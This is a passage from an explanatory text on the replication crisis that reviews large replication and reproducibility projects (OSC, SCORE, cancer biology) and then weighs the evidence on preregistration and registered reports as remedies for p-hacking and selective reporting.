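Surveys count only the practices that researchers remember and admit to. Another approach is to check published results. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of those data agree with it, and replicable if a study with new data agrees with it.

### From precognition to 100 replications

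Daryl Bem's 2011 paper on precognition did much to start psychologists checking published findings. According to Replication Index, it reported nine barely significant results in favour of extrasensory perception, which other researchers soon failed to replicate. Few psychologists had believed in precognition, so the failures surprised hardly anyone. It was more worrying that ordinary methods had produced so much apparent evidence for it. If nobody can see the future, honest tests would almost never produce nine such results by luck. In the same year, Simmons and colleagues offered an explanation by showing that flexible analysis could produce false positives.

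That November, a group called the Open Science Collaboration began repeating published psychology studies to see how many results would hold up. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015) reported the outcome of 100 replications by 270 contributors. The contributors took the studies from three journals, used the original materials when they could get them, and asked the original researchers to review each plan.

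Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all those effects were real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 35 were. The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to one of 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### SCORE: testing claims on new data

The broadest evidence now comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It replicated many findings to test whether people or machines could predict which ones would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, drawing claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science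 journals.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of these papers. Reviewers checked each plan before the work began. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original study had not used. The median sample size was 545, compared with 206 in the originals.

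A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a significant effect in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated, though a paper with several claims could count as a partial success. Of the replications, 40.4% found no significant effect, and 9.7% found a significant effect that contradicted the original. If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 93% of the replications should have succeeded, given their average statistical power.

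The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The share of variation that two measurements have in common, which is the square of their correlation, fell proportionally more, from about 6% to about 1%.

Replication success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, with psychology, the field with the worst reputation, at 49%. The education figure is based on 13 papers, and differences of this size between fields could easily be due to chance.

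The replication rate of "about half" also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Several of these measures use a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with a study's data.

| Measure of success | Papers that passed |
|---|---|
| The old and new data together give a significant effect | 75% |
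| The replication is significant in the same direction | 49% |
| The new estimate lies inside the original study's confidence interval | 39% |
| The original estimate lies inside the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

The first measure is generous because it counts the original evidence again, including any bias in it. The last is strict because a large replication has a narrow interval, which easily excludes the original estimate even when both studies found an effect. The two confidence-interval measures also count a replication as a failure when it finds a bigger effect than the original did. A theorist who only needs to know whether an effect exists might reasonably use the 49%. Anyone deciding whether a school should pay for a memory course also needs to know the size of the effect, and should give more weight to the bottom rows.

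None of these rates is a reliable estimate for social science as a whole. SCORE selected 1,500 eligible papers by stratified random sampling, but teams started work on only 198 and finished 164, and which papers they covered depended on cost and on who was available. Tyner and colleagues say that the missing studies could be either more or less replicable than the completed ones.

### SCORE: recalculating the published numbers

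Reproducing a result requires the original data but no new data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried this with a random sample of 600 SCORE papers. They looked for each paper's data in its supplements, in online repositories and on the authors' websites, then emailed the authors if they had found nothing. They obtained data for 144 papers (24%) and could rebuild the datasets for some others from public sources such as a census.

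An analyst ran the original code or, if there was none, wrote new code from the paper's description. A reproduction counted as precise if it matched every number, and as approximate if it came within 15% of the original figures and within 0.05 for p-values. Of the 143 papers that Miske and colleagues tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately.

| What the analysts had | At least approximate | Precise |
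|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| A dataset rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

(The figures for data only come from the accepted manuscript, whose other rates differ from the published ones by up to three percentage points.)

The bottom row doesn't mean that most of those papers misreported their results, because rebuilding a dataset involves dozens of small decisions that papers seldom describe, and the analyst may have made different ones or made a mistake. The top row is more troubling, because nearly a quarter of those papers didn't reproduce precisely even though the analysts had both the data and the code.

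Data were available for 16% of papers in journals with no policy on sharing or checking, and for 66% to 100% in journals that had one. The fields that adopted such policies may already have had better habits. Still, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) also suggests that these policies help, since it reanalyzed 110 articles from journals with mandatory sharing and reproduced more than 85% of the claims. Among SCORE's 62 journals, the proportion requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

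Checking reproducibility helps catch errors but almost never catches questionable practices. All three of the "p = 0.04" papers about the memory course would reproduce. The researcher who left out the memory test did the arithmetic on reading correctly. The one who swapped two pairs of pupils would share a spreadsheet that already contained the swap, and the one who invented ten pairs would share a spreadsheet that included them. Shared data would expose the missing memory test only if the file included the memory scores and someone looked at them.

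SCORE tested robustness by having independent analysts rework the data from 100 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that reproducibility, replicability and robustness are only weakly related, so a paper that passes one test may well fail another.

### Preclinical cancer research

Low replication rates also occur outside the social sciences. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they could replicate only 25% and 11%, respectively, of promising studies in cancer biology and related fields, but they released very little about which studies they had tried or how. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology later did this kind of work publicly, covering preclinical research, which uses cells and animals before any trial in patients.

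The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original authors. For 32% of the experiments, those authors gave no help or did not reply. Once laboratory work began, two thirds of the protocols needed changes, and the teams could carry out only 41% of those changes.

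*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the experiments the project completed. Of 97 positive effects with numerical results, 42 (43%) were significant in the same direction in the replications. About 87% should have been if the original and new experiments were statistically consistent. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. The samples were tiny, with a median size of 8 for positive effects in the original papers and 12 in the replications. The completed experiments may also be unrepresentative, since they were the ones whose methods the teams managed to work out.

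### Why replications fail

A failed replication shows only that two studies disagree, which can happen for several reasons besides questionable practices, so these figures do not measure how much p-hacking goes on. Tyner and colleagues list many of the possible reasons but did not try to establish which was responsible.

Sometimes a replication misses a real effect. Estimates of these projects' high power are based on the original effect sizes, so if those were exaggerated, the true power was lower. A study with 545 participants is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25, but has only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Some of SCORE's failed replications therefore probably missed small, real effects.

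If most failures were near misses, many of their p-values would be fairly close to 0.05. In the cancer project, Errington and colleagues found that the p-values of the non-significant replications were spread about as evenly as if none of the effects existed. But there were so few results that this test could fail to detect many near misses.

Choosing only positive results for replication also makes it likely that the replications will find smaller effects, because significant estimates tend to be too large, as described earlier. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and each study has 206 participants, the typical sample in SCORE's original papers. If journals publish only the significant results, the average published correlation will be about 0.18. Selection could therefore account for around half of the gap between 0.10 and 0.25, even if no researcher misused a statistical test. This calculation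 is crude because it treats a very mixed set of studies as if they were all typical.

There is good evidence of strong selection for significant results. Tyner and colleagues counted every claim in 200 of the papers and found that 90% were significant. When teams retested claims from this literature with larger samples, only about half replicated. Unless the original studies had some advantage that the replications lacked, researchers must have obtained many more non-significant results than their papers contain. These figures cannot show whether those results are missing because of p-hacking, unreported studies or journals' preferences.

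#### The dispute over changed populations and methods

The original studies might have had the advantage of the right participants and procedures. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the Open Science Collaboration had changed the studies too much. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another original study tested the wording of a charity appeal posted to Koreans. Its replication sent 771,408 emails to people all over the world, and almost nobody responded.

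Gilbert and colleagues used data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies, to estimate how many failures such differences could cause. They treated each laboratory's result as an "original" and checked whether the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval. Only 65.5% did. By that estimate, about 34 of the 100 psychology replications would have failed even if every original effect were real.

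Gilbert and colleagues also noted that the original researchers had endorsed 69% of the replication plans. Of the endorsed replications, 59.7% succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the rest. They concluded that the data were consistent with psychology being highly replicable.

Members of the collaboration answered in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). Their best point is that random differences between laboratories should make effects larger about as often as smaller, which is roughly what happened in Many Labs. But 83% of the collaboration's replications found a smaller effect than the original.

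Gilbert and colleagues could reply that a clumsy procedure weakens effects more often than it strengthens them, and they took the gap between endorsed and unendorsed plans as evidence that this had happened. Anderson and colleagues suggested that researchers who doubted their own findings may have been slower to endorse a replication, which would also explain the gap. Of the researchers who gave no endorsement, 18 had never answered and only 11 had raised concerns. Ratings of how closely each replication resembled its original had almost no correlation with success (0.015). The original researchers had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues cited as examples, and a fourth study on the list had replicated successfully.

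Rerunning the disputed studies with better plans tests more directly whether poor plans caused the failures. A later project, Many Labs 5, did this for ten studies. Expert reviewers revised the plans, and several laboratories ran both versions. The revised plans produced effects about as small as the old ones. This suggests that poor plans did not cause most of the failures, although the ten studies may not be representative.

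Much of the statistical argument was about how often one study's estimate should fall inside another's confidence interval. Lakens (2016), who had worked on the original project, thought it was a mistake to use this measure because it has no reliable benchmark. He wrote that nobody can know how many replications should have failed by chance. Anderson and colleagues wrote that neither optimistic nor pessimistic conclusions were yet warranted.

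#### Whether the replicators were at fault

SCORE provides some evidence on incompetent replication. A team that reuses an existing dataset cannot botch an experiment, yet these replications succeeded about as often (51%) as those that collected new data (48%). The comparison is loose, because the two groups came from different fields. Forecasts are also informative. In two SCORE exercises, people predicted the outcomes correctly 76% and 78% of the time. They could hardly have foreseen accidents in the laboratory, so they must have been picking up on something about the claims, perhaps that the evidence was thin or that the effect sounded fragile. (None of the three machine methods predicted outcomes consistently well.)

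#### What is left for questionable practices

Poor replications and changed populations explain some failures but probably not most of them. That leaves exaggerated and false original findings. Questionable practices can produce these, but so can honest research if few of the hypotheses tested are true. In Ulrich and Miller's model, the replication rate is 45% if nobody p-hacks but only 10% of hypotheses are true, and 48% if half are true and researchers p-hack without limit. SCORE's replication rate of 49% is consistent with either scenario.

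A replication rate therefore indicates how far to trust a literature, but not what caused its errors. Comparing what researchers planned with what they published, as Turner and colleagues did with the drug regulator's files, gives better evidence of questionable practices. Even that comparison doesn't show what a researcher knew. Alice and Carol both reported one outcome out of ten, so their findings would fail to replicate equally often, whatever each of them knew.

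### Whether results have become sturdier

In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) looked for signs that psychologists' research habits had improved since 2011, using p-values from 240,355 articles published from 2004 to 2024. In the years up to 2011, an average of 32% of an article's significant p-values were weak (between 0.01 and 0.05). By 2024, that average had fallen to nearly 26%, with declines in every branch of psychology.

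Weak p-values are worth tracking because findings that have them tend to fail to replicate. Bogdan cites an analysis of 103 replications in which 74% succeeded when the original p-value was 0.005 or lower, but only 28% when it was between 0.005 and 0.05.

The fall could mean that researchers are p-hacking less, or that they are running bigger studies, since a real effect usually gives a smaller p-value in a larger sample. Bogdan reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that the median sample in social psychology rose from 80–100 participants to about 250. Science's *‘A Big Win’* describes weak results as a potential marker of either poor practices or small samples. Larger samples are an improvement, but they give little protection against p-hacking.

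The current level of 26% is also less reassuring than it seems, because it could arise in at least two ways. Every significant result could reflect a real effect and every study could have 80% power, as in a well-run science. Or more than a fifth of the significant results could be false positives, with the rest coming from studies with 95% power. Bogdan's count also includes every p-value in the text of a results section, so a routine check that participants understood the instructions counts as much as the test of the main hypothesis.

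Incentives have only partly improved. Articles with stronger p-values now appear in more prestigious journals and receive more citations, but researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest p-values. Bogdan attributes about two thirds of that pattern to these researchers' preference for expensive, laborious topics, where large samples are hard to get.

Replication projects have not yet shown a matching improvement. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax compared 31 of them in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026) and found no overall trend towards better replicability. Within SCORE, papers from 2018 did not replicate significantly more often than papers from 2009. This comparison is weak evidence against progress, because in 2018 only about a quarter of SCORE's journals required authors to share data, and many later reforms had not had time to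 take effect. A better test would be to replicate a random sample of papers from the 2020s as carefully as SCORE replicated papers from the previous decade.

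## Preregistration: fixing the analysis before seeing the data

Preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analyses, which the researcher makes before seeing the data. Readers can then compare the published paper with the plan. Turner and colleagues could catch switched outcomes in antidepressant trials because the drug regulator had the companies' plans on file, but most studies have no such file. If a researcher tests memory and reading but writes only about reading, her readers can't learn that she set out to study memory.

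Medicine adopted preregistration first. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, Poole, Linden and colleagues (2024) recount that from 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required clinical trials to be publicly registered before enrolling patients, as a condition of publication. The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomized trials in 2013, and psychologists took up preregistration in the same decade. Uptake is still patchy, and Poole and colleagues found preregistrations for only 2% of the articles that six autism journals published between 2011 and 2022. *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?* (2026) describes uptake in the life sciences as low.

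### What a preregistration contains

Researchers usually preregister by filling in a form on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, list the core contents: the hypotheses, the measures, the sampling plan, the steps for processing the data, and the statistical tests along with the conclusions they will support. AsPredicted asks 11 questions, and the standard Open Science Framework form has 14 compulsory ones. The site dates the document and keeps it, so the researcher can't quietly rewrite it later. Nobody reviews the quality of the answers. (For a registered report, by contrast, a journal reviews the plan before the results exist.)

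How much the form achieves therefore depends on what the researcher writes in it. For a study of the memory course, she might fill it in loosely or strictly:

| Choice | Loose entry | Strict entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Cognitive performance" | "Words recalled from a list of 30 on the day after the course. We will test no other outcome." |
| Sample | "Around 40 pupils" | "20 pairs. We will not look at any scores until all 40 pupils have taken the test." |
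| Exclusions | "We will remove outliers" | "We will drop a pair only if a pupil misses the test or the two scores tie. We will keep every other score, however extreme." |
| Test | "We will compare the groups" | "A two-sided sign test on the pairs, with a threshold of 0.05" |

(The sign test is the coin-toss calculation from the original example.) The strict entries allow only one analysis. The loose entries allow 18, because she could analyse memory, reading or arithmetic, use any of three cut-offs for outliers, and choose between two tests. She could publish any of the 18 and truthfully write that she had followed her preregistration.

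Poole and colleagues scored preregistrations with a tool that rates each choice from 0 to 3. A preregistration gets 0 for a choice it leaves out, 2 for one it specifies precisely, and 3 only if it also rules out doing anything else. The last requirement matters because a plan to test memory with a precise method doesn't stop the researcher from testing reading as well.

A strict plan can still allow for surprises. It can include a rule for a foreseeable problem, such as what to do if a quarter of the pupils drop out, and researchers can also depart from it. Binney and colleagues call preregistration "a plan not a prison", and ask only that researchers report and explain each change.

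### What it can and cannot block

Preregistration guards against both p-hacking and forking paths by settling the choices before the data can influence them. It also exposes HARKing and switched outcomes, because readers can look up what the researcher predicted and which outcome she meant to test. She can still explore the data. If reading improves unexpectedly, for example, she can report it and say she hadn't planned to look.

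The effect of preregistration depends on what a researcher knows and whether she is willing to lie. Alice, who doesn't know that reporting one outcome out of ten is misleading, has to name her outcome on the form before she has results to choose from. Carol, who does know, could still report selectively, but she would have to depart from a public plan and hope that nobody checks. Diane is willing to lie to reviewers, so she could also analyse the data first and then file a "plan" that matches the result.

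Preregistration leaves many problems unsolved. A preregistered study can still contain invented pupils, a typing slip or a loaded survey question, and it can be far too small. Preregistration also doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true. In the earlier example of 100 courses where 10 worked, about half the significant findings were false even though every researcher had fixed the analysis in advance.

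Preregistration cannot force anyone to publish, but it lets outsiders count what is missing. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, followed up 5,057 hypotheses from 317 studies that economists had registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% had publicly available results. Of those results, 64% were null, and there was little evidence that null results were more likely to go missing than others. So economists leave many results unreported, but apparently not mainly to hide null results. The same team ran an experiment on how to get more results released. Contacting authors directly increased the proportion of hypotheses with public results by 6.2 percentage points, but making authors aware of the problem had no significant effect.

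### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence in favour of registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

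Kaplan and Irvin suggest that once researchers had declared a main outcome, they could no longer swap it for one with a better result. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

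However, registration arrived for all the trials at once, so the comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. For example, the later trials were no more likely to compare the treatment with an established drug instead of a placebo. But Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, or that the institute's closer involvement in designing trials had made a difference.

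The trials also changed in what they measured. According to Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are often easier to shift than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used such a measure as their main outcome. This explains some of the drop but not most of it. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

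Twelve of the later trials began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so researchers could not have registered them there at the outset. They may well have declared their outcomes before seeing any results, but registration before publication doesn't guarantee that. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. The drop is what we would expect if registration had stopped researchers from switching outcomes, and it is too large to be due to chance, but we don't know how much of it registration caused.

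### Matched studies in psychology

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, avoided the problem of changing times by comparing studies from the same year. They took 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge from a journal or a $1,000 prize for publishing preregistered work, and left out registered reports. They matched each one with a study that was not preregistered but cited much of the same literature.

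| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample | 216 | 116 |

The difference in effect size was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, although they should have if preregistration prevented much p-hacking.

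This is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. The margin of error is wide. If the rate of positive results is 68% for ordinary studies, van den Akker and colleagues' 99% interval is consistent with anything from about 55% to 79% for preregistered ones. They also counted tests of the preregistered hypotheses in preregistered studies, but had no such list for the others, so there they counted nearly everything in the results section. That included minor tests that are probably less often positive, which could hide a real difference. Two earlier comparisons they cite found fewer positive results among preregistered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both included registered reports.

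The larger samples are the clearest difference, and preregistration could have caused them, since the forms prompt researchers to justify their sample size. But researchers choose whether to preregister, and van den Akker and colleagues point out that those who do may simply be more conscientious. The same doubt applies to *Preregistration Works*, a study of animal experiments in which 22 preregistered papers averaged 0.79 for reporting quality, compared with 0.64 for papers matched by author and 0.59 for papers matched by journal. Matching by author should remove some of the difference between careful and careless teams, but it covered only 13 papers. In *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026) concluded that the claim in the title was too strong for the design to support.

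Van den Akker and colleagues also show how to depart from a plan properly. After preregistering their own study, they realised that including predictions of no effect would make the comparison unfair. They left those predictions out, disclosed the change, and reported the result both with and without them, finding little difference.

### Registration with and without a plan in economics

Economists can register a trial in the American Economic Association's registry with only an outline; a detailed analysis plan is optional. Because the plan is optional, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could examine the effects of registration and analysis plans separately in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the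 trials before completion, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

Registration alone seemed to have no effect. In the caliper test, which checks for bunching around the 5% threshold, results from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results from other trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second method estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

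Among the registered trials, though, results near the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. The publication advantage for significant results was also smaller, at 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one.

There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that plans work and registration alone doesn't. Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis of plans, and they call it exploratory. They found no difference at the 10% threshold. On the caliper test, trials with a plan differed significantly from registered trials without one, but not from unregistered trials. If plans prevented p-hacking, trials with a plan should have done better than both groups. Perhaps some economists who register without a plan want credit for very little commitment, and their results make the trials with plans look better. Brodeur and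 colleagues also warn that the advantage might not survive if journals made plans compulsory.

They also checked how specific the registrations were. They classed an outcome such as "health outcomes" as vague and "incidence of cardiac arrest" as specific. Surprisingly, specific registrations showed no clear sign of less p-hacking. This may be because authors didn't stick to them. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration.

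### Loose plans, silent changes and late registration

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, recently examined what happens to preregistered plans after researchers file them. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises 67 reports by independent teams on 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the reports covered an article with at least one preregistered study.

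Over 90% of the plans gave the hypotheses, the main outcome, the sample size, the statistical model and the rules for excluding participants. Only a little more than half gave the control variables, fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data, and fewer than 10% included a correction for multiple tests. These gaps can let false results through. Simmons and colleagues were able to "show" that a Beatles song made students younger by controlling for father's age.

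In 42 of the 50 cases, the published article departed from the plan. A departure can be an improvement, and the authors disclosed at least some of their changes in 25 of those cases, but they disclosed none in the other 17. Poole and colleagues found worse problems in autism research, where 14 of the 31 preregistrations they sampled lacked basic details, often the analysis plan itself. Of the 14 papers they could assess in full, only 28% followed the plan or reported every change.

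Authors who don't disclose deviations from their preregistration run little risk of being caught. Binney and colleagues note that few if any journals, even among those that award badges for preregistration, require editors or reviewers to read the preregistration. A badge therefore probably doesn't mean that anyone compared it with the paper.

Even a reader who compares a plan with the published paper can check only the steps that the authors have made public. When the Institute for Replication's teams started from the authors' final dataset, they fully reproduced 58% of the articles and failed completely with 9%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28% and failed completely with 37%. Many of these failures were probably due to missing files rather than wrong results, since the raw data were fully available for only 46% of the articles. But researchers exclude participants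 and construct variables between the raw data and the final dataset, and the plans were also least detailed about these steps.

Suppose the memory-course pupils win 14 of 20 pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.115. If the researcher finds reasons to remove two of the six lost pairs while cleaning the data, she has 14 wins out of 18 and a p-value of 0.031. Anyone who reruns her analysis on the cleaned file will also get 0.031. Unless her plan covered cleaning, or she shares the raw scores, nobody else can tell that the result depends on removing those two pairs.

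Late registration is even harder to detect. A date stamp proves when a researcher filed a plan, but not what data she had already seen. Brodeur and colleagues' study of economics counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, by which time some of the data may have been in for months. Only 29 articles would have qualified if the study had required registration before the trial began. Brodeur and colleagues also wrote their own plan after collecting the test results. They say they had not yet analysed anything, but they can't prove it, so they describe their whole study as exploratory. A dishonest researcher could also file several plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, because AsPredicted lets researchers keep preregistrations private indefinitely.

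### A retracted paper on rigour

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings and then tried to replicate them. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded, compared with about half in earlier projects. The researchers credited large samples, preregistration and openness about methods.

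Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, objected that the authors had not preregistered the paper's own central analysis. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors said the authors had incorrectly described the analyses behind its main claim as preregistered, and had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because the statements about preregistration were incorrect, but disputed the editors' other concerns.

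The laboratories had preregistered the individual experiments, and the findings may well be solid, so the retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails. But the laboratories lacked a plan for measuring replicability across the whole project. Even with one, the paper could not have shown that preregistration improved replicability, because it had no comparison group without preregistration. The retraction doesn't establish intent either. With dozens of separate preregistrations, the authors could honestly have lost track of what each one covered. But the incorrect statement got past the authors, reviewers and editors of a paper about rigour, so it is unlikely that anyone reliably catches such statements elsewhere.

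### Whether fixing a poor test improves it

Some methodologists think preregistration wouldn't address the real problem even if everyone followed their plans perfectly. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that we can learn about a theory from a test only if the theory really implies the prediction. In their view, preregistering a prediction doesn't strengthen its connection to the theory, and if the theory strictly implies the prediction, it doesn't matter when the prediction was written down.

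Devezer and colleagues make a statistical version of the argument in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021). They argue that preregistration can't make an invalid inference valid, and that a valid inference doesn't require it. The researcher who tested men or women, whichever showed the larger difference, could preregister that rule, follow it, and still have a false-positive rate of 9.75% instead of 5%. She could also preregister nothing, correct her p-value for having chosen between two groups, and have a valid test.

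Daniël Lakens, who worked on the project to replicate 100 psychology studies, accepts that preregistration doesn't make a test good. According to Binney and colleagues, his position is that preregistration lets readers judge how severely the researcher has tested a claim. A test is severe, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false.

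In the same example, suppose the researcher reports a test of the men with a p-value of 0.04. A reader who looks up her registered rule can see that the test was less severe than it appears and work out that the p-value should be about 0.078. Without the record, the reader sees an ordinary test of men and has no reason to correct the p-value. The researcher could correct it herself, but only if she knows what she would have done with different data, and readers would have to take her word for it. Devezer and colleagues are right that a date stamp doesn't change the mathematics, but it does allow someone other than the researcher to do the right calculation.

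Lakens's reply works less well against Szollosi and colleagues. Beall and Tracy could have preregistered that women wear more red or pink on days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. A significant result would have been hard to attribute to forking paths, but it would have been weak evidence for their theory, because the theory would have fitted several other patterns equally well. This weakness hardly matters for a practical question, such as whether a school should buy the memory course. The school wants to know if the course works, and a severe test of that is worth having whatever the theory behind it.

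Researchers still disagree about preregistration. The psychologist Luke Conway had earlier cited the matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues against it, and in October 2026 he reviewed the best evidence that its supporters had sent him. In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) concedes that preregistration can play a small, useful role but calls the movement behind it more like a religion than a science. He also quotes Lakens and colleagues' own remark that it is worth asking whether bias in the literature is "substantial enough to warrant the widespread implementation of preregistration". The evidence on switched outcomes and missing results suggests that it is, at least for research that people will act on. But Lakens's defence depends on somebody comparing the preregistration with the paper, which took the COMPare team hours for each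 trial.

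## Registered reports: review before the results exist

A registered report is an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. The reviewers' job includes comparing the paper with the plan. *Cortex*, a journal that publishes a lot of neuropsychology, launched the format in 2013, and hundreds of journals now offer it.

### The two stages

Suppose the researcher with the memory course chooses this format. Before she recruits anyone, she sends the journal her introduction, hypothesis, methods and analysis plan. At this first stage, reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. One of them might point out that 20 pairs of pupils are too few, and ask for 50. If she satisfies the reviewers, the journal gives her in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish the paper whatever she finds, as long as she follows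 the plan and interprets the results sensibly.

She then collects the data. Binney and colleagues explain that she can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with an editor's approval. At the second stage, she submits the same introduction and methods with the results and discussion added. Reviewers check that she followed the approved plan and that her conclusions follow from the evidence. They can't use the course's failure or a new objection to the design as grounds for rejecting the paper. She can still add exploratory findings, but her main conclusion must be about memory.

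Unlike preregistration alone, a registered report requires someone other than the author to check the plan, first while a bad design can still be fixed and again when the paper is finished. The journal's decision to publish also no longer depends on the result, which removes the journal's part in publication bias.

With a registered report, a reviewer could warn Alice about selective reporting while she was still planning the study. Carol needs no warning, but she would have much less to gain from reporting selectively, since the journal would publish her paper whatever the results. Diane could still write her "plan" after running the study, but the reviewers might then ask for changes that she could no longer make.

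### Fewer positive results

If the format reduces selective reporting, registered reports should contain more negative results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports they found in psychology up to November 2018 with 152 ordinary articles, drawn at random from those that used a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper and counted the result as positive if the authors reported full or partial support. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

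The 96% success rate is hard to explain without selection. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, they would need about 96% power to succeed so often, and Ulrich and Miller put median power in psychology at 36%. Counting partial support as success raises the rate, but is unlikely to close a gap that large. Honest research could easily produce the 44% rate. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it would do so if 46% of the hypotheses were true.

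The size of the difference is less certain, because the two groups of papers came mostly from different journals. Only three journals in the sample published both kinds. Scheel and colleagues also suspected that successful hypotheses tend to come first in ordinary papers. O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), dealt with both problems. She matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and coded every hypothesis she could identify. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), itself a registered report, also matched articles by journal and year, in sport and exercise science.

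| Comparison | Hypotheses counted | Positive in registered reports | Positive in ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First in each paper | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | All (average per paper) | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues | First in each paper | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues | All | 54% | 79% |

From the first row to the second, the figure for registered reports hardly changes, while the figure for ordinary articles falls by 18 percentage points. This suggests that a good part of the original gap came from the choice of ordinary articles and from looking only at first hypotheses. The remaining gap of 32 points is still large. But O'Mahony's coders knew which papers were registered reports, and she did not preregister the study because she developed the coding rules as she went along.

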